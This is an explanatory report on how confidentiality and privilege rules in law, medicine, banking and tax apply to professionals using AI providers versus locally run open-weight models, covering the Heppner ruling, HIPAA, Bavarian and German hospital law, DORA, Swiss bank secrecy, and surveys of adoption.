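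Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on possible defence arguments. Some of what he typed had come from his lawyers, and he later shared the reports with them, but they had not told him to use Claude. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

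Rakoff rejected attorney-client privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not between a client and a lawyer, which he considered enough to defeat the claim. Second, the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to others, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff thought this point closer, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors tested Claude, it replied that it could not give formal legal advice.

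The consumer terms therefore mattered, but they were not decisive, because a local model would have removed only the second reason. If Heppner had run an open-weight model on a laptop at home, no company could have trained on his reports or disclosed them. But he would still have been communicating with something other than a lawyer, and the FBI could still have taken the laptop. The documents in the case came from his house, not from Anthropic's servers.

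The second reason also rested more on what Anthropic's policy permitted than on what the company did. Rakoff cited the policy of February 2025, when Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations by default. A court that reads terms this way might give little weight to a lawyer's switching off training in a consumer account if the terms still permit disclosure to third parties. A business contract that forbids both training and disclosure is a much better basis for claiming confidentiality.

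### What the ruling means for a lawyer's own prompts

A lawyer who asks a model to summarise the merger memo is in a different position from Heppner because the memo is already a confidential communication from lawyer to client. The question is whether sending it to a provider waives the privilege. Rakoff held in a footnote that Heppner waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by entering it into Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider. Read alone, the footnote would apply equally to a business service with zero retention.

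Other parts of the opinion support a narrower reading. Rakoff based his finding of no confidentiality on the privacy policy as well as the use of an outside platform. He also accepted that Claude might arguably have worked like a skilled professional acting as the lawyers' agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. American courts have long applied this idea to people such as accountants who help a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Rakoff also relied on an earlier decision that users have little privacy interest in conversations that a platform keeps in the normal course of its business, but a provider under a zero-retention agreement does not keep them.

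Law firms have mostly taken the narrower view. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that using generative AI automatically waives privilege, and Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications* (2026) stresses that the tool was a consumer product. AI Law Wiki's *United States v. Heppner* also expects that courts may treat business tools with confidentiality assurances differently. This seems the better reading, since lawyers have long used outside email and document services without losing privilege. But Heppner's case did not involve a business service, so the ruling did not settle how privilege applies to one.

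The Upper Tribunal did not settle the question for Britain either. A British lawyer can cite its remarks in favour of closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot but should not treat them as a guarantee.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Rakoff rejected this because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. That reasoning did not depend on the privacy policy, so a local model would not have helped. Rakoff also disagreed with a 2021 decision from the same court, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction.

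AI Law Wiki pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which the court protected work product that a party had prepared with AI. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the federal rule for civil cases expressly covers documents that a party prepares for litigation, while Heppner faced criminal charges. Work product protection is also harder to waive than attorney-client privilege, because disclosure to an outsider usually destroys it only if the disclosure makes the material substantially more likely to reach the opponent. Under that test, using a provider that promises confidentiality and keeps no data poses little risk of waiver.

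A firm's choice of tool cannot protect against what its clients do. Even if the firm kept its memo on an offline machine throughout, the manufacturer's chief executive might paste it into a personal chatbot account to get a simpler explanation, and under Rakoff's reasoning the company could then struggle to claim privilege over it. Lawyers who rely on local models for confidentiality should therefore also tell clients not to paste legal advice into consumer tools, or give them a safe tool to use.

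### Documents that belong to an opponent

In American lawsuits, each side often has to give the other confidential documents. A protective order then restricts who may see them and for what purpose. Suppose the merger falls through and the manufacturer sues its rival. The rival hands over its customer list, and the manufacturer's lawyer wants an AI model to compare it with the manufacturer's sales records. The manufacturer cannot consent to this, because the secret belongs to the rival. A contract between the law firm and its AI provider cannot replace the court's permission either.

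Whether a lawyer may share documents covered by a confidentiality order with an AI provider depends on the order's wording. Many orders let lawyers share documents with outside vendors that the case requires, often after the vendor signs an undertaking to obey the order. An AI provider might count as such a vendor, but a large one is unlikely to sign undertakings for individual lawsuits. An order may also set conditions on AI specifically, such as a ban on tools whose providers keep the documents or train on them. Zero retention would meet such a condition, except where its terms still let the provider keep data. If the order allows no outside recipients but doesn't ban AI altogether, the firm can use AI only by running a model on its own machines or getting the order changed.

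Local models create their own problem when the case ends, because protective orders commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's documents. A firm has to find and delete every passage it copied from the customer list, including those in any prompt history it keeps and in the records it holds for customer-held monitoring. If the firm has trained its model on the list, deleting the files may not be enough, because the model may have memorised parts of it. A firm that used a zero-retention service and stored no prompts itself would have less to delete.

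## What the rules in medicine, banking and accountancy require

Doctors, bankers and accountants also have a duty of confidentiality, but statutes and supervisors' guidance spell it out in more detail for them than for lawyers. These rules often set out what a contract with a provider must contain. A few also limit where the information may go. Until 2022, for example, a Bavarian law would in effect have required hospitals themselves to run any AI that read medical records.

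### American patient records

A clinic might want a model to turn a recorded appointment into a letter to the patient's specialist. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA applies to most clinics, hospitals and health insurers. A company that handles patient information for one of them is a "business associate" and must sign a business associate agreement. In October 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued guidance on this for cloud companies. Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) quotes its basic principle that a cloud company hired "to create, receive, maintain, or transmit" electronic patient information is a business associate.

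The agreement must state how the company may use and disclose the information and require it to follow HIPAA's security rule, according to the law firm Hunton. The clinic does not need the patient's consent, because HIPAA allows it to share information for treatment, payment and its own operations.

A clinic that wants its prompts deleted at once needs a business associate agreement as well as a zero-retention term. ZwillGen's *HIPAA and the Cloud* (2016) reports that a company storing only encrypted records is a business associate even if it has no key to read them. An AI provider has a weaker case for an exemption because it has to read the recording to write the letter. HHS exempts companies that only carry data, such as internet service providers, but an AI provider does more than that.

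Not having an agreement is itself a violation. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement with an organisation that had put more than 3,000 people's records on a cloud server without one. The provider's ordinary terms must also match the agreement. For example, they should not stop the clinic from reaching its own records, according to Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016). A clinic should therefore check what happens to its stored files if an AI provider suspends its account after a misuse alert.

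HIPAA does not clearly forbid an AI provider's staff from reading flagged prompts. A business associate agreement may let the provider use patient information for its own "proper management and administration", and the provider could argue that this includes monitoring for misuse. A clinic that objects has to exclude human review in the contract.

HIPAA also does not require patient data to stay on the clinic's machines or in the United States. The HHS guidance allows storage abroad, though the clinic has to consider the location when it assesses its risks. Some state laws are stricter. Since 2023, Florida has required many healthcare providers that store patient records off-site to keep them in the United States, its territories or Canada. HIPAA does not oblige cloud companies to let customers audit them, so a clinic that wants that right has to negotiate for it.

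If the clinic runs the model on its own server, it has no provider to sign an agreement with, but the security rule still applies to the server. A contractor who maintains the server and can see the records becomes a business associate.

### AI note-taking in the NHS

In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. NHS England expects hospitals and GP practices to buy these tools from outside suppliers. They have to assess a tool's data-protection risks and clinical safety before using it. A tool that summarises the conversation, rather than just transcribing it, is likely to count as a medical device and need registration.

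The NHS generally treats patients as having agreed to the sharing of information for their own care, so a doctor does not need a signed form for each recording. Patients should still know about the tool and be able to object. The guidance does not require the model to run inside the hospital. A hospital that built its own scribe from an open-weight model would probably have to do the safety work that a supplier would normally do.

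### Bavaria before and after 2022

Bavaria's hospital act used to let only another hospital process medical data on a hospital's behalf, though outside companies could process administrative data. The state's two data-protection authorities explained in *Auftragsdatenverarbeitung bei der Aktenverwaltung in bayerischen öffentlichen und privaten Krankenhäusern* (2016) that the rule was meant to keep the circle of people who saw medical data small and well qualified. Bavaria's constitutional court had upheld the rule in 1989, on the understanding that what mattered was whether the data left the hospital's custody.

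Custody meant exclusive control as well as location. An outside company could work on the hospital's premises if the hospital kept the keys and instructed and supervised the company's staff. It could also store data off-site if the hospital encrypted the data first and the company had no access to the key. Paper files in a locked container did not qualify, because anyone who opened the container could read them. Even a hospital's own IT subsidiary counted as an outside company.

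Because a model cannot work on encrypted records, this rule would have excluded nearly every outside AI service. The hospital would have had to run the model on its own premises or ask another hospital to run it.

The authorities thought the rule was workable because their 2015 survey of public hospitals had found lawful solutions for every kind of outsourcing. But *Amendment to the Bavarian Hospitals Act*, by the law firm Noerr, points out that the rule blocked cloud services that the GDPR and the criminal law on professional secrecy would already have allowed in principle.

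Bavaria repealed its rule that hospitals must keep patient data on site, with effect from 1 June 2022. Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 27 Datenschutz* gives the current text, which lets a hospital use other companies to process patient data if it makes sure that they take special protective measures. The hospital must stop if there are signs that the arrangement harms patients' interests.

Under the part of the custody rule that survives, hospital doctors may let other people use patient data for research only if the data stay in the hospital's custody. If the old definition of custody still applies, a researcher who pastes such records into an outside chatbot probably breaks this condition.

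The legislature admitted that the repeal removed proven protections and hoped that hospitals would agree on common safeguards. The state's data-protection commissioner also called for such safeguards in *Auftragsverarbeitung bei bayerischen öffentlichen Krankenhäusern* (2022). The paper warned that IT companies become more attractive to hackers if many hospitals use the same few, and that if someone outside Europe can open records stored in Europe, that access can count as a transfer abroad.

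### The rest of Germany

Other German states have their own hospital laws, and *Datenverarbeitung und Landeskrankenhausgesetze* (2025), a survey by Medtronic, shows how much they vary. North Rhine-Westphalia repealed its separate health-data law in July 2025 and now relies on general data-protection law. In Saxony-Anhalt, a hospital must tell patients before it uses an outside processor and let them object. Medtronic wants uniform rules. It makes medical devices and processes some hospitals' scans on its own systems, so it has a commercial interest in looser rules.

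Thuringia allows a hospital to outsource only if this avoids disruption to its work or saves money, and the hospital has to notify its supervisory authority first. The Saarland also requires a reason, such as saving money. German lawyers do not face this test. In these two states, the cost of local AI could affect whether outsourcing is lawful. If a hospital can run a good enough model itself for the same price, it may struggle to justify sending records to a provider.

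A federal rule, section 393 of Book V of the Social Code, has applied since July 2024 across the statutory health system, which covers about 90% of the population, according to Inside Privacy's *Germany Enacts Stricter Requirements for the Processing of Health Data*. Under the text reproduced by the association of private hospitals (BDPK, 2026), cloud services may process health data only in Germany, in the EU or a country with equivalent status, or in another country that the EU has formally found to protect personal data adequately. The company that processes the data needs an establishment in Germany and a current certificate under C5, the federal IT security office's standard for cloud services.

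The section therefore requires health data to stay in certain countries, but not in the hospital. It does not exclude all American companies, since the EU adopted an adequacy decision for certified ones in 2023. But the BDPK reports that some people read the rule as forbidding even the theoretical possibility of access from a country without such a decision. On that reading, a hospital would be in breach if its provider employed reviewers in such a country who could open a flagged prompt. Critics in heise online's *Consultants* argue that the German rule violates EU law.

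The BDPK wants the rule loosened and claims that only cloud infrastructure can support new AI applications, now or in the future. The claim is true of the leading American models but not of small open-weight ones.

Running the model in-house may not avoid section 393 either. The German Hospital Federation (DKG, 2025) complained that the legal definition of a cloud service does not exclude systems a hospital operates itself, and asked for an exemption from the C5 certificate. In June 2026 the BDPK quoted a definition that still contained no such exemption. A hospital group that runs one model for several clinics from a shared server might therefore need the certificate, which would remove part of the advantage of self-hosting.

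### American banks

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act allows a bank to send a customer's loan application to an AI provider for summarising without asking the customer, if the provider works on the bank's behalf and the contract stops it from using the information for anything else. Binding federal security standards also require the bank to choose such providers carefully and make them protect the information.

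Supervisors also issue guidance on managing these companies, currently the Federal Reserve's 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. Its starting principle is that a bank must operate safely and obey the law whether it does the work itself or hires someone. According to National Law Review, the guidance suggests considering contract terms such as confidentiality, subcontracting, the right to audit and require remediation, business continuity and termination. Supervisors therefore expect banks to be able to inspect a provider and leave it, but the guidance is not binding.

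Even that expectation may soon become vaguer. In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing the current guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal drops the detailed lists for contract negotiation and monitoring, and examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. A bank could decide that other factors make up for a provider's refusal to allow site visits or share information, which would help banks that buy from large AI companies. It could also leave low-risk suppliers, including some legal advisers, out of its inventory, and so might have no record of a law firm that passes the bank's documents to an AI provider.

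The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish.

Banks also have to manage the risk that a model's output is wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a loan-scoring formula but not a language model that summarises the application, whether that model runs locally or on a provider's servers.

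The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that, despite the exclusion, general expectations on risk management and governance still apply to these tools, and that the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners have methods they can use now.

The new model-risk guidance still shows what banks would gain from local models if the agencies extended it to cover those models. It notes that vendors may withhold the code, data or methodology that a bank would have for a model it developed internally. An open-weight model falls in between, since the bank gets the trained parameters but often not the training data. The American Fintech Council (2026) and other industry groups complain that generative models change continuously and do not suit one-time checks. A bank that runs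 its own copy avoids those changes, although the model may still behave differently in different contexts.

### The EU's rules on banks' technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, turns many of these suggestions into law for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Every contract for a technology service has to state where the supplier processes data and guarantee that the firm can recover its data if the supplier fails. The firm also has to keep a register of these contracts.

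The requirements are stricter for services that support a critical or important function. The bank, its appointed auditors and its supervisors must have the right to inspect the supplier. The bank also needs an exit plan for moving the service to another supplier or bringing it in-house. A tool that screens payments for fraud may well support such a function, but one that tidies up meeting notes probably does not.

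A provider's published terms may not be enough for such a tool. A bank would want the right to examine how the provider enforces zero retention and who can open flagged prompts. This may be one reason large banks helped design customer-held monitoring, since a bank that stores the records itself can show an inspector more.

DORA does not require local models, but it gives banks a reason to keep one available. A bank that has tested an open-weight model on the same task can switch to it if its provider raises prices, withdraws a model or suspends the account. The bank would have to keep testing the replacement, because an untried plan may fail when it is needed.

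Moving the model does not necessarily exempt a bank from these rules. Rented cloud machines count as a technology service, and so do machines that a sister company runs for the bank. Even if it runs the model on its own hardware, the bank has to manage security risks, test its systems and report major incidents. In November 2025, EU authorities named the first 19 technology suppliers they would oversee directly. The list included European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

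### Where breaking bank secrecy is a crime

In Switzerland, Article 47 of the Banking Act makes it a crime for a bank's employees and agents to reveal customers' secrets, with up to three years in prison for doing so deliberately. Negligence can lead to a fine. The Swiss supervisor nonetheless allows outsourcing, provided that it, the bank and the bank's auditors can inspect the work.

A Swiss company bound to secrecy can usually count as the bank's agent. Lawyers are less sure that a company abroad can, so banks often hide customers' identities from foreign companies or ask customers for a waiver. Hiding identities often works for banks, because the law protects the link between a customer and their affairs. But a loan application from the only cable-car manufacturer in a canton identifies the customer even without a name. For documents like that, a local model or a provider in Switzerland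 is safer.

Luxembourg also punishes breaches of bank secrecy. A bank may outsource if the customer has accepted the outsourcing, the type of information the bank will send and the country it will go to. A bank that switches to an AI provider in another country may therefore have to ask its customers to accept the change. Singapore has a similar crime but permits disclosure for outsourcing, subject to conditions.

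### Tax returns

An American accountant who asks a model to look for missed deductions in a client's tax return faces unusually specific rules. According to *When Is Consent Enough?*, section 6713 of the tax code imposes a civil penalty of $250 for each unlawful disclosure or use of return information, up to $10,000 a year. Section 7216 makes knowing or reckless violations a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

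The main way to avoid a violation is to get the taxpayer's signed consent before the disclosure. The consent must identify the recipient and the purpose. As under the ABA's opinion, a general sentence in an engagement letter is unlikely to be enough.

Treasury regulations let a tax preparer send a client's information without consent to another preparer in the United States, or to a company that provides auxiliary services such as tax software, if the recipient makes no substantive decisions that affect the tax owed. This exception seems to cover a model that copies figures from a scanned form, but it may not cover one that advises whether a home office is deductible. The Tax Adviser reports that the Internal Revenue Service's Advisory Council wants more guidance on protecting taxpayer information, because the existing standards predate today's AI tools.

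Sending tax return information to a preparer abroad generally requires the taxpayer's consent, and The Tax Adviser notes that the rules on sending Social Security numbers overseas are stricter. An accountant should therefore ask where the provider runs the model as well as where it stores the text.

A local model avoids most of these questions because the accountant discloses nothing. If an outside tool would need signed consent from every client, a firm with 800 individual clients would not have to collect 800 signatures if it used a local model instead. But the law also penalises unauthorised use, so a firm could break the rule by training its own model on old returns to improve its service to other clients, even if it sent nothing outside.

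The Internal Revenue Service has also issued general advice in an alert of 24 June 2026, which holds practitioners fully responsible for the confidentiality of client data, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Issues Guidelines on AI Use*. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that firms must adopt policies on secure data handling and on vetting outside AI tools, and keep documents showing that they comply. The AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, stresses in *Introductory guidelines for responsible AI use in federal tax practice* (2026) that practitioners do not have to avoid AI altogether.

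For confidential work outside tax preparation, the AICPA's code of conduct lets an accountant use an outside service provider if the client specifically consents, or if a contract protects confidentiality and the accountant is reasonably sure that the provider has suitable safeguards. Most American state bars take a similar position.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who may receive the information | Contract | Consent | Must it stay in-house or in the country? |
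|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, United States | Business associates | Business associate agreement | Not needed for treatment, payment or operations | No, but some states restrict location |
| NHS England, ambient scribes | Vetted suppliers | Data-processing terms | Implied for the patient's own care | Not in-house |
| Bavaria, until May 2022 | For medical data, other hospitals; outsiders only in the hospital's custody or if they cannot read it | Written, with the hospital in control | – | In effect, in a hospital |
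| Bavaria, since June 2022 | Any suitable processor | Data-processing agreement under the GDPR | Not generally needed for processors | Only some research data |
| Section 393, Germany | Cloud services with a C5 certificate | – | – | Approved countries only |
| 2023 third-party guidance, United States | Vetted suppliers | Audit and termination terms suggested | – | No |
| DORA, EU | Vetted suppliers | Audit rights and exit plan compulsory for critical functions | – | No |
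| Article 47, Switzerland | The bank's agents | Outsourcing contract with audit rights | Often sought if a foreign company can identify customers | No |
| Section 7216, United States | Other US preparers and auxiliary services | – | Signed consent outside the exceptions | No, but sending it abroad generally needs consent |

The reasons to use local models come mostly from rules on consent and location, and they are strongest for American tax preparers whose tools give substantive advice. Swiss banks with files that identify clients have a similar reason if their provider is abroad, as do hospitals in German states that require them to justify outsourcing. HIPAA and DORA instead encourage contracts with providers, although a tested local model is a useful reserve for the exit plans DORA requires.

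None of these rules deals specifically with misuse monitoring, so a hospital or bank has to work out from general terms about permitted use whether a provider's staff may read a flagged prompt. American bank supervisors also haven't specified how a bank should validate a language model, either one it runs itself or one it buys as a service.

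## Whether regulated organisations are moving to local models

Most of the rules let professionals use outside providers, and most law firms that use AI have done so. The clearest large move to local models has been in Chinese hospitals, which began installing open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in February 2025. It is hard to tell how much the duty of confidentiality influenced either choice, because organisations also care about price, adapting a model to their work and the risk of losing access to it.

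### What lawyers use

Surveys of lawyers usually record which AI product a firm uses, not where the model runs. SKILLS (2025), for example, asked firms with more than 200 lawyers, "Has your firm licensed a large language model?" A firm that pays for access to OpenAI's models and a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own server could both answer yes.

The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), whose members range from small boutiques to global firms, publishes a detailed annual survey. In the 2026 edition, 94% of firms were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier (Ambrogi, 2026, *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*). Combe, Genty and colleagues surveyed individual lawyers for the French national council of bars and interviewed 36 of them at length (*L’intelligence artificielle et la profession d’avocat*, 2025). The table adds two smaller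 sources, the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) and *Auswertung der Umfrage zur KI-Nutzung der bayerischen Anwaltschaft* from the Bavarian lawyers' association (Bayerischer Anwaltverband).

| Survey | Respondents | Question about tools | Main answers | Sign of local models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILTA 2026, in Ambrogi | Over 500 firms in a dozen countries | Which tools the firm uses or is exploring | Microsoft 365 Copilot 76%, CoCounsel 44%, Claude 44%, Harvey 43% | None among the leading products |
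| Combe and colleagues, April to May 2025 | 4,457 French lawyers, 6% of those contacted | "Which generative AI tools do you use in your firm?" (translated) | ChatGPT 64%, Doctrine 30%, GenIA-L 27%, Copilot 22%, where the firm uses AI | 4% had developed their own AI |
| State Bar of Texas, 2026 | Texas attorneys | Which tools they use | ChatGPT 63%, Westlaw/CoCounsel 30%, among the 62% who use AI | None among the headline results |
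| Bayerischer Anwaltverband, apparently 2024 | 558 lawyers, 88% of them in practices of up to ten people | Which AI tools they use in client work | DeepL 70%, ChatGPT 69%, among the 38% who use AI | None listed, but 15% of AI users named other tools |

The leading products all normally run on a provider's machines. Large firms use them more than small firms do, even though large firms could most easily afford their own servers and the staff to run them. In the ILTA survey, 88% of firms with at least 700 lawyers used or were exploring Microsoft 365 Copilot, compared with 59% of firms with fewer than 50 lawyers. For Harvey, a legal AI service, the figures were 84% and 22%. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) found that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that detailed their technology used legal-specific AI tools in 2025. These firms may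 also run local models for some work. But they have not treated the duty of confidentiality as a reason to avoid providers altogether, even though generative AI came second, after their own users' behaviour, when ILTA asked firms to name their biggest security challenges.

The French figure of 4% is a poor measure of local deployment because a firm can build its own tool on a provider's API, and a lawyer who downloads an open-weight model has not developed one. Combe and colleagues found more direct evidence in their interviews, where a few "pioneers" were trying open models on their own PCs to protect data. More French lawyers seem to avoid AI because of confidentiality than adopt local models because of it. Of the 421 respondents who did not want to use generative AI at work, 44% (about 185 people) gave fear for the confidentiality of their data as a reason. About 120 respondents said their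 firm had developed its own AI, for any reason and whether or not it ran locally.

The word "private" also causes confusion. In *The AI question law firms should answer before a client asks it* (Legal Futures, 2026), Vytenis Sakalas, head of the AI deployment company Moterra, describes running Claude inside a law firm's own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. A firm that bought this might well tell a survey that its AI is private or self-hosted. The firm would control the account and the logs, but another company would still run the model, because Claude can't be downloaded.

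### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. By late June 2025 they had found 58 installations of DeepSeek models in 48 of the hospitals. The first was on 10 February at a hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, three weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. By a month after that first installation, the total had reached 37.

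The hospitals described 37 of the 58 installations as private and did not disclose the arrangement for the other 21. One hospital also used a cloud version. The hospitals wanted the models for work that involves patient records, including help with diagnosis (35 installations) and clinical documentation (29). They moved quickly, and only 21 of the announcements clearly mentioned any assessment before use.

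These figures leave out hospitals that used another company's model through a provider, because the researchers counted only DeepSeek. They also come from publicity, and a hospital has more reason to announce a secure private system than a subscription.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) studied announcements from January to March 2025 in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*. Of the 20 top-ranked hospitals they listed, 14 reported local deployment and the arrangement at the other six was unknown, which does not fully support their conclusion that all the hospitals they surveyed preferred local deployment. They also listed ten lower-ranked hospitals, all with local models. They chose these ten as early adopters, so the list cannot show how common the practice was, but it does show that local deployment had spread beyond elite hospitals. Rongxian Second People's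 Hospital, for example, had installed a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the researchers worked for Digital Health China Technologies, which develops AI models with hospitals, so they had a commercial interest in the trend.

Lv and colleagues attribute the preference for local models partly to policy requirements and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records. At the PLA General Hospital, a military hospital in Beijing, data had to stay inside the hospital. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* (2025), Chang, Xu and Wei, neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, call privacy paramount but also point to DeepSeek's open release, low cost and reasoning ability.

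The timing helps separate these motives. Chinese hospitals had patients' secrets to protect long before 2025, but according to Jiang and colleagues, the use of language models in real healthcare had been limited until then, partly because of cost and infrastructure. In early 2025, a cheap, capable model became available for anyone to download. So price and open weights probably explain why hospitals acted when they did, while confidentiality and policy explain why they put the model inside the hospital. HIPAA does not require patient data to stay in-house, so the Chinese figures are a poor guide to what American hospitals will do.

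The public evidence on banks is thinner. Several of the largest American banks helped Anthropic design monitoring that leaves the records with the customer, which suggests they wanted to keep using a provider's models on better terms. A bank that uses a provider may also keep a local model in reserve, as exit plans under the EU's DORA rules encourage. Outsiders would see the contract with the provider but probably not the local model.

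### The move to the cloud as a precedent

Law firms faced a similar choice when software companies began offering to store their documents. American ethics committees, including the Illinois State Bar Association's in 2016, accepted outside storage if lawyers took reasonable care.

Firms then moved to the cloud, though it took years. ILTA's 2025 survey covered 580 firms with more than 152,000 lawyers. ILTA's *Navigating the Tides of Change* reports that 88% of firms were mostly in the cloud or moved further into it with every upgrade, and that 76% had a cloud-based document management system. Only 2% remained hesitant, and most of those had fewer than 50 lawyers. ILTA attributes the move to easier remote work, less work for IT staff and the ability of several people to edit a document at once. The ethics opinions removed an obstacle, but convenience seems to have caused the move.

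If AI follows the same path, most American firms will stay with providers. But legal permission alone is not enough to make lawyers use them. German law has allowed lawyers to hire outside companies under a secrecy contract since 2017, yet 55% of the lawyers in the Bavarian survey used no cloud software, and 42% neither used it nor planned to within two years. A further 37% used only software with servers in the EU.

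Germany's criminal penalty for revealing secrets may not be the main reason for this caution. In the survey, 24% of lawyers who advised only businesses used no cloud software, compared with 57% of the rest, although both groups work under the same criminal law. The first group had only 34 members, so the 24% figure is imprecise, but the size of the gap suggests that the kind of practice matters a good deal. It probably also accounts for a good deal of the contrast with ILTA's members, most of whom work in much larger firms.

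### Price, customisation and fear of losing access

Companies without any professional duty of confidentiality are also adopting open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were choosing Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. So a rise in downloads of open-weight models, even among law firms, would be weak evidence of concern about confidentiality.

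The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress followed that advice, a law firm or accountant working on a federal contract might have to give up a Chinese model even if it ran on an offline machine.

Price may start to matter more to law firms. Goodman reports in the Law Gazette, the magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, that legal AI vendors are moving from flat fees to charges based on use. Monthly token use at one vendor, Harvey, rose from 1 trillion in January 2026 to between 12 and 13 trillion in May, after it switched from chat to agents that work through many steps. Hélder Santos of the law firm Bird & Bird told Goodman that flat rates backed by venture capital had hidden the true cost. A firm that pays by use and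 gives agents a lot of routine work has a reason to look for a cheaper model, whether or not the files are sensitive.

Organisations that customise AI often still rely on a provider. Goodman reports that more firms are developing "proprietary" AI, but mostly in partnership with Anthropic, OpenAI, Palantir or Microsoft. Harvey is also working on models that law firms could own. Chinese hospitals took customisation further, and West China Hospital built its own 72-billion-parameter model. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court was concerned about secrecy and also wanted a model suited to the Swiss justice system.

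Fear of losing access to provider-run models became more concrete in June 2026. According to Goodman, the US government ordered Anthropic on 13 June to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of national security concerns. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited list of organisations responsible for critical American infrastructure, but did not yet allow the return of Fable 5. Another account says Anthropic withdrew the models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, but 1 July can at most be the date when other customers regained access.

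Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days, so few law firms can have depended on it yet. But the order showed that a firm in London or Paris can lose a model overnight because of a dispute it has no part in. Running Claude in the firm's own cloud account would not have helped, because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. A downloaded model would have kept working, and so would a model from a second provider, unless the government restricted that one too. OpenAI did limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group that the government had cleared. The risk of losing access is therefore a good reason to have an alternative ready, but the firm would not need to own the hardware, because open-weight models also run on rented machines.

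Ordinary companies also restrict AI to protect their own secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relaying a report by The Information, describes companies that limit which models their staff may use and for which tasks, because they fear that AI developers will train models on their intellectual property. Their precautions are much like those of a careful law firm, although they don't face discipline from a bar association for leaks.

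### Unapproved use of consumer tools

Lawyers may use outside AI even when their firm forbids it. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports on an autumn 2025 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal software company. Nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work, more than double the share a year earlier, but most firms had no formal AI policy or training. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) adds that 43% of the survey's respondents said their firm had no policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said it had a written policy that it enforced. Clio, another vendor, found that more than half of solo and small practices had no policy, and that many of the tools they used most were generic consumer products.

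These numbers do not measure forbidden use directly. A lawyer at a firm without a policy breaks no internal rule by using ChatGPT, and some who report using it have a business account that their firm chose. But many lawyers are uneasy. Only 11% of the French lawyers said they would trust a generative AI to respect the confidentiality of personal information they gave it, although 62% used one at work. Some presumably leave sensitive information out of their prompts. *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026) describes small-firm lawyers who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but are unsure whether they may upload client documents.

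Others may be using cloud services without realising it. In the Bavarian survey, about 26% of all respondents used ChatGPT in client work, but only 8% said they used cloud software with servers in the United States or in a place they did not know. Of the remaining 18%, a few may have used a version hosted in Europe, but most probably did not think of ChatGPT as cloud software, so a rule against American cloud services might not have occurred to them.

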